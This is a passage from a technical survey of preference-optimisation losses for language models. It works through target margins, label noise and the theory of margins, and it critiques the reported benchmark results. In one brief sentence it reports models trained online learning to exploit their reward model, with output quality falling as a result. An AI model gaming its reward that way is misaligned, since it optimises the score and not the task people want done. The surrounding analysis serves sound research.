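Applying the steps of the DPO derivation to this objective gives SimPO without its length normalisation or margin. Çağatan and Akgün describe these two parts as practical additions, and they view the margin γ as a fixed substitute for the reference gap in DPO.

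Their evidence is that the average reference gap in each batch stayed within a narrow range while they trained a 1-billion-parameter model with DPO. But a batch average doesn't show how much the gap varies between pairs. Yang and colleagues measured a wide spread across individual pairs, which a constant can't reproduce.

Çağatan and Akgün then tried the entropy bonus in online training, where the policy keeps generating new responses and a reward model scores them. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, all three learned to exploit the reward model and their summaries got worse. At lower rates the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point. The entropy bonus grows when a response becomes less likely, so nothing in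 the training objective keeps the policy close to its starting model.

SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs, did not produce these failures. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and the target margin stabilise it, but they did not compare SimPO with and without the margin, and they ran each configuration only once.

### Tuning β and γ

β scales the scores, so raising it from 2 to 10 while γ stays at 1 lowers the target from 0.5 to 0.1 nats per token. Sun writes γ inside the bracket that β multiplies, so in that notation β = 2 and γ = 1 give a target of 1 nat per token instead of 0.5.

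Fan and colleagues point out that β also changes how much each pair influences training. Ignoring γ, the gradient with respect to d, the gap per token, has size β / (1 + e^(βd)). Doubling β from 5 to 10 raises it from 4.6 to 9.9 on a misordered pair with d = −0.5, but lowers it from 0.38 to 0.07 on a pair with d = 0.5. The best β therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind a dataset contains.

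They argue that the best γ also depends on the data. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of similar quality, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On pairs with clearer differences, the win rate stayed between 30% and 32%. But the runs on similar pairs used β = 2 and the others used β = 10, so the largest target was 3 nats per token for the similar pairs and 0.6 for the others. A target of 3 nats requires the chosen response's tokens to be, on average, about 20 times as probable as the rejected response's, which could explain the 3.2% win rate regardless of the data.

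ξ-DPO removes β by dividing the gap by the size of the two averages. If a is a response's average log-probability, then

ρ = (a_chosen − a_rejected) / |a_chosen + a_rejected|

loss = LeakyReLU(ξ − ρ)²

Average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.2 give ρ = 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2. Log-probabilities are never positive, so ρ lies between −1 and 1. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero, so the loss is quadratic below the target and nearly flat above it. Without that flattening, training pulled wide gaps back towards ξ, and the length-controlled win rate on Llama 3 with ArmoRM labels fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.

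Fan and colleagues compute ρ for every pair before training and set the target ξ to a high percentile of those values. They use the 95th percentile if a strong reward model labelled the pairs and the 99.9th if a weaker one did. This gave targets from 0.28 to 0.90. At ξ = 0.35, the rejected response's average log-probability must be about twice as far below zero as the chosen one's, and at 0.90 it must be 19 times as far.

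ξ-DPO beat SimPO's length-controlled win rate on all four chat datasets, by 1.9 to 3.3 points. When the team trained models to write database queries, the two were almost level, with 69.0% of ξ-DPO's queries and 68.7% of SimPO's giving the right result. The method still needs a correct judgement about the labels. Using the 99.9th percentile on the strongly labelled Llama 3 data cut the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, and the model began to repeat itself. Using the 95th on Mistral's weaker labels cut it from 33.2% to 29.3%, slightly below SimPO.

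## ODPO, MMPO and γ-PO: a different margin for each pair

SimPO and ξ-DPO set the same target for every pair, whether the chosen response is far better than the rejected one or barely better. Varying the target requires an estimate of how much better the chosen response is. This estimate can come from outside the model, as when annotators' ratings set the margins for Llama 2's reward model. Later sections cover two other outside sources, the semantic distance between responses and a teacher model's scores. The estimate can also come from the model's own current score gaps, which take no extra work to obtain but may be wrong.

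### ODPO: an offset from quality scores

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought score-based margins to policy training. Their method, ODPO, puts a target margin m into the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(u − m), with m = α × f(d)

Here u is the gap between DPO's implicit rewards, d is the difference between the two responses' quality scores, and f is any increasing function. The parameter α sets the size of the offset, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO.

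ODPO's derivation assumes that a judge perceives each response's reward plus independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, so if the true reward gap is u, the perceived gap exceeds zero with probability σ(u), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. By the same calculation, the perceived gap exceeds m with probability σ(u − m), and ODPO maximises this probability.

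In the main experiments, f is the logarithm and α is 1. The loss then simplifies to log(1 + d × e^(−u)), and its gradient weight at the start of training, when u = 0, is d / (1 + d). DPO's starting weight is 0.5 on every pair. ODPO's is 0.01 when the scores differ by 0.01, 0.33 when they differ by 0.5 and 0.67 when they differ by 2. The offset is negative whenever d is below 1, so ODPO gives those pairs less weight than DPO does.

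In the first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 2, so that two positive reviews could differ by at most 0.5, and a positive and a negative one by at least 1. Compared with DPO, ODPO therefore weakened the starting push on every pair with matching sentiment and strengthened it by at most a third on the others, so much of its effect here came from giving weak preferences less weight.

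Amini and colleagues ran each method with 14 values of β and compared the reward with the KL divergence from the starting model. They then picked out the results that no other result beat on both measures. All of these came from ODPO with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% did with 7,500. In a second experiment, on reducing toxic text, all of them came from ODPO with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, and 57% did with 10,000. With the two smaller datasets, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost by half. Oddly, DPO nearly caught up when given only 1,000 more pairs, so unstable training may explain part of the difference.

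The choice of f also mattered. The film-review model reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL of 0.4 with the logarithm, but only at a KL of about 1 with the raw score difference, which is never negative.

The evidence from human scores is weaker. A 6-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts, with offsets based on people's grades on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 chose ODPO's summaries over DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 prompts per temperature, each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

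### MMPO: a soft label instead of an offset

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, turn the quality difference d into a target probability p:

p = σ(γd)

loss = −p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u)

The coefficient γ sets how quickly the probability p approaches 1 as the difference grows. RankNet used the same cross-entropy loss, and cDPO is the special case where p is the same for every pair. Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO) works for both reward models and DPO.

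Suppose GPT-4 scores the chosen response 8 and the rejected one 6, and γ is 1.1. The target probability p is then σ(2.2), or 90%. The gradient weight is p − σ(u), which is zero when the model's score gap u is 2.2. The table compares this soft label with an offset of the same size, m = 2.2.

| Score gap u | Weight with soft label | Weight with offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
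| 2.2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| 8 | −0.10 | 0.003 |

The offset loss keeps widening the gap, as any logistic loss does when every label favors the same response. The soft label also counts the rejected response as the winner with a weight of 10%, so the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, and training narrows any wider gap. The gradient that narrows the gap never exceeds 1 − p, so a pair with a very wide gap cannot dominate an update as it can under a squared loss.

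Kim and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the scores, and on answers from Reddit, where d was the difference in net votes. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10.

| Model and data | Before | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma-2B, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma-7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
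| Gemma-7B, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | – | 7.41 | 7.58 |

MMPO helped most on the Reddit votes, where DPO made the larger Gemma model worse than it had been before training. MMPO's leads on UltraFeedback are too small to mean much, because Kim and colleagues reported whichever checkpoint scored highest on MT-Bench, and their other runs suggest that scores vary by several tenths. Dropping the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with tied scores cut DPO's result from 7.40 to 6.93, but keeping only the 35% with score differences above 2 gave 7.07. Softening every label equally, as cDPO does, gave 7.12 with either 10% or 20% smoothing.

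MMPO also ordered more pairs correctly. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62.3% for the 2B policy and from 73.0% to 75.6% for the 7B policy. Separate reward models improved by 2.1 and 1.3 points, although the larger model's reasoning score fell from 70.2% to 64.1%.

Kim and colleagues measured calibration on the part of RewardBench that comes from older preference datasets. The 7B DPO model was overconfident at some probability levels and underconfident at others, and MMPO's ECE was much lower. In one Reddit pair, the answers had 142 and 140 net votes, which gives a target of 65% at γ = 0.3. DPO assigned the chosen answer a probability of 96%, and MMPO assigned it 69%.

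Good calibration requires γd to match the log odds of people's choices, but the method doesn't ensure this. Kim and colleagues chose γ by validation accuracy. On UltraFeedback they used 2.2 for the 2B model and 1.1 for the 7B model, so the target for a score difference of 2 is 99% for the 2B model and 90% for the 7B model. The share of people who prefer a response can't depend on the size of the model being trained, so γ is partly a tuning parameter. The vote difference is also a crude measure, since it treats 142 votes against 140 the same as 3 against 1.

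The finite target restrained the gaps over longer training. In the third pass over UltraFeedback, DPO's average gap on validation pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while MMPO's gap stayed moderate and its score improved. MMPO reward models were also more reliable for picking the best of many responses. The quality of the chosen response peaked at 64 candidates with ordinary reward models but was still rising at 256 with MMPO.

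### γ-PO: higher targets for well-separated pairs

ODPO and MMPO need quality scores, which many datasets lack. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, use the model's own score gaps instead. They assume that a narrow gap often indicates an unreliable label. Their method, γ-PO, works with either DPO's score or SimPO's:

1. Compute the score gap for every pair in the batch, and add gaps from recent batches to reduce sampling error.
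2. Start with the same target, γ₀, for every pair.
3. Holding the policy fixed, move some of the target from one pair to another so as to reduce the average logistic loss. The average target stays at γ₀, and a penalty with coefficient τ discourages unequal targets.
4. Put the resulting targets into the shifted logistic loss and update the policy.

Raising a pair's target increases its loss at a rate equal to its gradient weight, which is highest for badly misranked pairs. Step 3 therefore lowers the targets of misranked and ambiguous pairs and correspondingly raises the targets of pairs with wide gaps.

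At the solution, each target is proportional to exp(−γ₀w/τ), where w is the pair's gradient weight. Since w lies between 0 and 1, the highest target can be at most e^(γ₀/τ) times the lowest. For Llama 3, Sun and colleagues set γ₀ to 0.4 and τ to 10, so the highest target is at most 4% above the lowest. The limit is 1.5% for Mistral, 2.5% for Gemma 2 and 10.5% for Qwen2.5. Differences this small barely change the gradients, so according to the published formula, γ-SimPO should behave much like SimPO with a constant margin.

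The reported gains are larger than that suggests. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with Arena-Hard in brackets.

| Model | SimPO | γ-SimPO | DPO | γ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54.3% (31.5%) | 55.4% (37.3%) | 46.8% (32.7%) | 47.8% (35.1%) |
| Mistral | 29.3% (20.7%) | 31.2% (22.9%) | 22.5% (17.1%) | 23.8% (17.5%) |
| Gemma 2 | 70.9% (55.3%) | 72.0% (62.0%) | 67.8% (60.3%) | 70.6% (64.1%) |
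| Qwen2.5 | 33.3% (59.0%) | 39.0% (64.8%) | 32.3% (54.3%) | 34.4% (68.4%) |

Tuning may account for part of the difference. On Mistral, for example, γ-SimPO used γ₀ = 0.15, while the lowest margin tried for SimPO was 0.3. In the DPO comparison, γ-PO also adds a positive average target that plain DPO lacks. The AlpacaEval 2 results offer some support for the method, because SimPO gained most from it on Qwen2.5, where the formula lets the targets vary most.

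To test robustness, Sun and colleagues reversed 10% or 20% of the labels in Mistral's training data. γ-SimPO still had the highest average over three win rates, but reversing 20% of the labels lowered its average more than it lowered the others. γ-SimPO fell 4.3 points, from 29.0% to 24.7%, compared with 3.8 points for SimPO and 3.0 for a version of SimPO with softened labels.

### AMaPO: higher targets for misranked pairs

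Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, make the opposite assumption, that a misranked pair is one the model has yet to learn. They object that a constant margin keeps pushing on pairs that are already in the right order. In DPO, the reference gap can be negative on a misranked pair, which weakens the push exactly where the model is wrong. Their method starts from SimPO's score:

1. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation s of the score gaps in the batch.
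2. For each pair, compute k = μ(μ − u)/s. When μ is positive, k is positive for pairs with below-average gaps.
3. Set the target to β × e^k if k is positive and to zero otherwise.
4. Treat the target as a constant and apply the shifted logistic loss.

The next table applies both rules to a batch of three pairs. For γ-PO, it uses γ₀ = 1 and τ = 1, which makes the targets vary far more than in the published experiments. For AMaPO, it uses β = 3, about the best value in Deng and colleagues' tests.

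| Score gap | Weight, constant target of 1 | γ-PO target | γ-PO weight | AMaPO target | AMaPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 7.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 3.55 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.39 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.05 |

AMaPO has a much stronger effect. It also raises the target for the middle pair, which the model already orders correctly, because the cut-off is the batch average of 0.83 rather than zero. The target drops sharply at the cut-off. A pair with a gap just below the average has a target of about 3 and a weight of 0.90, while a pair just above it has no target and a weight of 0.30. If the batch average is negative, the formula instead gives targets to the pairs with above-average gaps.

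α-DPO, which Deng and colleagues include as a baseline, also uses an adaptive margin. Kruzhilov writes its loss as −log σ(u − c), where c is the margin, so it has the same form as ODPO's. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Setup | DPO | SimPO | α-DPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 46.6% | 46.1% |
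| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 17.2% | 24.3% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 34.2% | 34.5% |

The DPO and SimPO figures are identical to those in the SimPO paper, so differences in evaluation could contribute to AMaPO's lead. AMaPO and α-DPO scored within half a point of each other in both Instruct setups.

On RM-Bench, a test of ranking subtly different responses, AMaPO was 58.6% accurate with Llama-3-Base, compared with 56.9% for SimPO and 54.6% for DPO. On the hardest pairs, in which the better response has the worse style, AMaPO scored only 25.4%, SimPO 23.3% and DPO 15.0%. All three did much worse than random guessing, so AMaPO's focus on misranked pairs did little to remove the preference for style.

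The effect of removing parts of AMaPO depended on the setup in Deng and colleagues' tests. Removing both the normalisation and the exponential lowered the win rate on Llama-3-Base from 26.3% to 20.7%. On Llama-3-Instruct, the same change raised it from 46.1% to 47.2%, and dropping the zero target for easy pairs raised it to 48.6%, though MT-Bench scores fell slightly. Label quality may partly explain the difference. The Instruct labels came from PairRM, a fairly weak ranking model, so more of the misranked pairs could have been mislabelled.

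### Wrong labels and hard cases

γ-PO and AMaPO thus treat the same misranked pair in opposite ways. If its label is wrong, AMaPO trains hard on an error. If the label is right, γ-PO weakens training where the model most needs it. The score gap alone cannot settle which is the case. A quality rating helps, because a pair that annotators rated as clear-cut and the model still misranks is more likely to be a hard case than a near-tie is.

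Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, proved a limit on how accurately any test can tell whether a single label is reversed. If the true score gap is known and the label is equally likely to be genuine or reversed, even the best test errs with probability 1 / (1 + e^|gap|), which is 50% for a gap of 0, 25% for a gap of 1.10 and 2% for a gap of 4. Finding every reversed label among n pairs requires gaps of at least about log n, or 9.9 for 20,000 pairs. A method can therefore detect reversed labels reliably only on pairs with large gaps.

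Their method, RW-DPO, gives each label a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. If the model's probability for the reported preference is q, the likelihood of the label is wq + (1 − w)(1 − q). Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train with ordinary DPO, with every w equal to 1.
2. Divide the score gaps by a robust measure of their spread.
3. Keep w at exactly 1 for pairs that the model orders correctly or only slightly misorders, and lower it for the rest.
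4. Continue training with the new weights, then repeat from step 2. A pair with w = 0.5 has no effect, and below 0.5 it pushes the model towards the opposite preference.

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with some labels reversed at random. They compared it with PLC-DPO, another recent method, which mixes the losses for the reported and reversed labels. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on unaltered labels.

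| Labels reversed | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Discounting doubtful labels clearly helped here, even though the methods identified the errors poorly. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the reversed pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones, so at most half of the pairs it down-weighted had wrong labels. PLC-DPO did equally well, although its corrections fell on reversed pairs no more often than chance. The benefit may come largely from limiting how strongly the model fits any doubtful pair.

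Discounting also suits random reversals, because they affect clear-cut pairs as often as close ones. In a simulation with errors only on clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the errors and 0.8% of the correct labels. Natural data provide some support too, since GPT-4 rejected most of the labels that the ten reward models described earlier contradicted most strongly.

A model is much less accurate at identifying reversed labels early in training. After one pass over the data, between 17% and 42% of RW-DPO's flags were correct, depending on the share of reversed labels. After two passes, between 24% and 50% were correct. Luo and colleagues therefore start reweighting only after an initial DPO run. But γ-PO adjusts its targets from the first batch and trains for a single pass. With DPO's score, every gap starts at zero, so there are no differences between pairs on which to base the first adjustments.

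Labels on close pairs cannot be checked in this way, and the evidence on whether to keep these pairs varies with the source of the scores. In Kim and colleagues' tests, dropping close pairs helped DPO on Reddit votes but hurt it on UltraFeedback. A difference of one or two votes may mean very little, whereas GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback can reflect a real difference in quality even when they are close.

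Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue that close pairs are useful but that DPO is the wrong loss for them. They divided UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by score difference and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates fell as the differences got smaller. They suspect that when two responses are similar, DPO often lowers the probability of both.

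MixDPO sorts the pairs from the largest score difference to the smallest and trains with DPO on those whose scores differ by at least 0.5. On the remaining 7,387 pairs, it uses ordinary supervised training on the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. A wrong label does less harm this way, because the model still learns from a response that is about as good as the better one.

With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% versus 9.4%) and MT-Bench (6.17 versus 5.94), but lower on Arena-Hard (a win rate of 16.6% versus 20.4%). With Mistral, it scored higher than DPO on all three benchmarks, though by only 0.2 points on Arena-Hard.

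The AlpacaEval result is also sensitive to the threshold and to errors in the scores. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, the win rate fell to 6.5%, and at 1.5 it was 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. When they simulated scoring errors by swapping the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, the win rate fell to 8.7%, slightly below plain DPO.

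## SA-DPO: a proof that margins are needed, and its limits

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, give a theoretical reason to worry about pairs of responses that are close in meaning, rather than close in quality. They prove that, for a broad class of models, lowering a surrogate loss such as DPO's need not lower the number of misordered pairs. They conclude that training requires a target margin. Their method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), uses a margin that grows with the difference in meaning between the two responses.

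### H-consistency

A surrogate loss is a good substitute for counting misordered pairs if a model with close to the lowest possible loss also has close to the lowest possible count. In classical theory, "lowest possible" means the lowest over all functions. A real network can represent only some functions, so H-consistency uses the lowest values within a fixed class of models, H.

Let E(h) be the share of pairs that model h misorders and L(h) its average surrogate loss. E* and L* are the lowest values of each within the class. The surrogate is H-consistent if, for every model in the class and every distribution of pairs,

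E(h) − E* + M_E ≤ f(L(h) − L* + M_L)

where f never decreases and f(0) = 0. The M terms, called minimizability gaps, allow for conflicts between pairs. M_L is the difference between L* and the average loss the class could reach by using a different model for each pair, and M_E is the same difference for the ranking error. Both are zero if one model is best on every pair. If f(t) were 2t, for example, a model within 0.01 of the lowest loss would misorder at most 2 percentage points more pairs than the best model in the class.

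### One pair of near-identical responses

The proof of the negative theorem needs only one pair of responses. Suppose the two responses are almost identical, every annotator prefers the first, and no model in the class can separate their scores by more than 0.01. The table gives the logistic loss for three models, with ties counted as errors.

| Model | Score gap | Loss | Excess loss | Ranking error |
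|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the class | 0.01 | 0.688 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal scores | 0 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Reversed order | −0.01 | 0.698 | 0.010 | 1 |

The model with equal scores is within 0.005 of the lowest loss, yet it gets the only pair wrong. Any valid f must therefore satisfy f(0.005) ≥ 1. Mohri and Zhong assume that the class is "equicontinuous", which here means that for any limit, however small, there is a pair whose scores differ by no more than that limit under every model in the class. Repeating the argument with ever closer pairs gives f(0) ≥ 1. The ranking error never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative.

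*Mind the Gap* goes further in its abstract, stating that ranking error can be high even when the surrogate loss is zero. The example does not show this, because its loss is near 0.69 and only the excess loss is near zero. Any misordered pair has a logistic loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. A model with an average loss of 0.1 can therefore misorder at most 0.1 / 0.69, or about 14%, of its pairs.

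In *Ranking with Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) had already proved a version of the theorem for networks whose scores can change only gradually with the input. Their remedy lets the model decline to rank two items closer than a set distance. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, no pair was closer than 0.3, the smallest threshold they tried. At a threshold of 0.7, the model declined to rank about 7% of pairs. The reported losses imply that it would have misordered roughly 11% of those, compared with 8.3% of all pairs. Similar images were somewhat harder to rank, but they were not the extreme pairs that the proof requires.

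### The bound with a margin

Mohri and Zhong first consider models whose scores for any two responses differ by at least γ. For the loss log(1 + e^(−βu)), the excess ranking error of these models is at most 1/(βγ) times the excess loss. Few networks meet this condition. If a network's preference between two responses reverses as its input varies continuously, the score gap must pass through zero, and so falls below γ.

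They therefore put the target margin γ inside the loss, as SimPO does with its constant margin. If Φ(u) is the original loss, the shifted loss is Φ(u − γ). A bound follows in three steps:

1. A misordered pair has u ≤ 0, so its shifted loss is at least Φ(−γ).
2. The loss on every other pair is at least zero.
3. The share of misordered pairs is therefore at most the average shifted loss divided by Φ(−γ).

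Splitting the average loss into the excess over the best in the class and the part that no model can remove gives

E(h) − E* + M_E ≤ [L_γ(h) − L_γ* + M_γ] / Φ(−γ) + A_γ

The subscript γ marks quantities computed with the shifted loss. To compute the approximation gap A_γ, we find the lowest shifted loss that the model class can reach on each pair separately, average these values and divide by Φ(−γ). We then subtract the lowest ranking error, computed in the same way. The gap is positive when the models cannot fully meet the target margin.

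With β = 1, the factor 1/Φ(−γ) is 1.44 at γ = 0, 0.76 at γ = 1 and 0.33 at γ = 3. So a larger margin shrinks the first term but can enlarge the second.

### Whether the margin is necessary

The lay summary of *Mind the Gap* calls the margin "mathematically necessary". In the one-pair example, which tests that claim directly, the shifted bound is as uninformative as the one it replaces. With γ = 1, the lowest shifted loss is Φ(−0.99) = 1.306, and Φ(−1) is 1.313, so the approximation gap is 1.306 / 1.313, or 0.994. The bound limits the ranking error to 0.994 for the best model, whose true error is 0, and to 1 for the model with equal scores. As the responses become harder to separate, the approximation gap tends to 1.

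The proof of the shifted bound also doesn't require a positive margin. All three steps work for the ordinary logistic loss, because Φ(0) is log 2. The negative theorem rules out bounds without an approximation gap, but the positive result includes that gap as an extra term. With this term, the ordinary and shifted losses both have a valid bound.

A margin can tighten or loosen the bound. If a model gives 90% of pairs a gap of 2 and the other 10% a gap of −2, the bound limits its ranking error to 47% with no margin, 45% with γ = 1 and 55% with γ = 3. For the exponential loss, e^(−u), a constant margin only multiplies the loss by e^γ, and Mohri and Zhong show that the margin then cancels out of the bound.

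The SA-DPO paper also proves that plain DPO is consistent if the dataset is finite, the labels do not conflict, some model orders every pair correctly and scores can grow without limit. Multiplying that model's scores by ever larger numbers then drives the loss towards zero. A misordered pair has a loss of at least 0.69, so in a dataset of 1,000 pairs it adds at least 0.00069 to the average. Any model with a lower average loss therefore orders every pair correctly.

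This result and the negative theorem need incompatible assumptions. If one model separates a pair by 0.01 and the class contains every rescaled version of that model, another member separates the same pair by 100. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length also allow only finitely many pairs, so if the class can order each of them correctly, the separation it can achieve on the hardest pair is greater than zero. Strictly, then, the negative theorem does not cover a language model with a fixed maximum length, though very similar responses may come close to its conditions.

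*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general guarantee for the plain logistic loss. It measures excess loss relative to the lowest loss over all functions, including those that score a pair directly instead of subtracting two separate scores. The shortfall in ranking accuracy is then at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess of 0.005 means a shortfall of at most 10 percentage points. In the one-pair example, the lowest loss is zero, so the model with equal scores has an excess of 0.69, which removes the small-excess problem.

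The guarantee is useful only if the model can get near that lowest loss. Wills and colleagues show that cycles and other departures from the Bradley–Terry model keep the loss above that minimum for any network that compares separate scores. If 75% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 75% prefer C to A, any strict ranking of the three agrees with at most 58% of judgments, while a function that judged each pair separately could reach 75%. A target margin cannot fix this, because the score gaps still sum to zero around the cycle.

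A limited model can also learn the wrong order even when its loss has a built-in target. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tests a policy that chooses among three responses but has only one adjustable parameter. DPO and IPO both ended with the wrong order and a lower average reward than before training. When the data compared each pair equally often, both raised the reward. IPO's fixed target did not prevent the wrong order in this example, although Mohri and Zhong credit it with providing the separation that consistency requires.

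In practice, DPO also leaves many pairs misordered by the policy's own likelihoods, mostly because of the reference gap rather than the near-ties in Mohri and Zhong's theorem. With β = 0.1, the policy does not favour the chosen response until the pair's loss falls below 0.31 for a reference gap of −10, or 0.007 for a gap of −50. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs had been corrected by the time the validation loss was lowest. A margin of 0.7 would do little to offset a reference gap of −50, because it only raises the effective target from −5 to −4.3.

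The negative theorem shows only that, when the model class is limited, a model can get close to the lowest loss the class can reach and still misorder pairs that the class can barely separate, with or without a margin. A margin may help training by pushing harder on pairs with small gaps, but only experiments can settle whether it does.

### Margins that grow with semantic distance

SA-DPO has the same form as ODPO, but its margin depends on how different the two responses are:

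loss = −log σ(u − τd)

Here d is the distance between the two responses and τ sets the scale. In the main experiments, a separate model converts each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance d is then 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Mohri and Zhong suggest edit distance for code, or a teacher's reward gap where one is available.

The SA-DPO paper argues that a constant margin forces a model to learn spurious differences between near-synonyms. It uses τ ≈ 3.4 so that the average margin is 0.7, the constant margin it selected for SimPO. The table gives the gradient weights for a pair with equal scores.

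| Semantic distance d | Target margin | Weight in SA-DPO | Weight in the loss with a proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 1.70 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

For near-identical responses, SA-DPO is almost the same as plain DPO. The margin therefore nearly disappears on these pairs, even though the negative theorem's case for a margin is based on them.

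The last column differs because the bound for pair-specific margins applies to a modified loss, which divides each pair's loss by Φ(−τd). At equal scores, this loss gives pairs of similar responses more weight than pairs of dissimilar ones, the reverse of SA-DPO. Mohri and Zhong say they made this change because a single factor for all pairs would become very large if the data contained near-identical responses. But for the logistic loss with β = 1, that factor never exceeds 1.44.

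Semantic distance is also an unreliable guide to how much better one response is. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" have similar wording, but one may be dangerous. Two equally good poems on the same theme may be far apart in meaning. A smaller margin for ambiguous pairs makes sense if annotators disagree about them more often, which Chittepu and colleagues assume in one of their noise tests. But they count a pair as ambiguous when one response is only slightly preferred, not when the two are similar in meaning. The margin also inflates confidence, most of all for dissimilar responses.

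Mohri and Zhong tested the method on 100 artificial pairs with nearly identical text. They trained Llama-3-8B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates only a small set of added weights, and set τ to 5.

| Method | Final loss | Final score gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.170 | about 1.70 |
| SA-DPO | 0.003 | about 6.32 |

Plain DPO's higher loss is what the logistic formula gives for a gap of 1.70. The SA-DPO paper interprets it as a failed attempt to enforce a margin between synonyms, but plain DPO has no such margin. SA-DPO reached its lower loss by separating the near-identical responses much further. Its gap implies a 99.8% probability that the chosen response is better, compared with 85% for DPO. If the responses are interchangeable, DPO's result is better.

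### Loss shapes for models with a limited score range

Suppose that no model in the class can produce a score gap wider than K, and that the target margin γ is larger than K. Even a model that orders every pair correctly then has a positive loss. To compare losses in this situation, Mohri and Zhong use the "margin-capacity profile":

ρ = Φ(K − γ) / Φ(−γ)

This is the lowest value the bound on the ranking error can take. The paper compares the logistic loss with hinge losses raised to a power, max(0, 1 − u)^k, for which ρ = (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k. The table uses K = 2, γ = 3 and β = 1. It adds the gradient weights for a pair that the model orders correctly with a gap of 2, first with the right label and then with the label reversed. The sigmoid loss is 1 − σ(u), which never exceeds 1.

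| Loss | Profile ρ | Weight, right label | Weight, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Hinge | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Squared hinge | 0.25 | 4 | 12 |
| Cubic hinge | 0.125 | 12 | 108 |

The cubic hinge has the tightest bound on ranking error, at 12.5%, compared with 43% for the logistic loss. The true error is zero in both cases, so only the theoretical guarantees differ.

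Lowering the target is a simpler remedy. At γ = 1, every hinge loss in the table has a profile of zero, because a gap of 2 meets the target. Mohri and Zhong's formula shows the profile of the steeper losses increasing with the margin, although they write that it decays to zero for large margins. With K = 2, the cubic hinge's profile rises from 0.125 at γ = 3 to 0.51 at γ = 9 and tends to 1 as γ grows.

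Steep losses are also sensitive to wrong labels. Under the cubic hinge, one mislabelled pair in the table affects the model update as much as nine correctly labelled ones, compared with 1.4 under the logistic loss. Real preference data may contain many mislabelled pairs. In the data behind the ten-model ensemble described earlier, about a quarter of the pairs had suspect labels.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, recommend losses at the other end of the table. They use symmetric losses such as the sigmoid, for which Φ(u) + Φ(−u) is a constant C. If a share e of labels is reversed at random, the expected loss on a pair is

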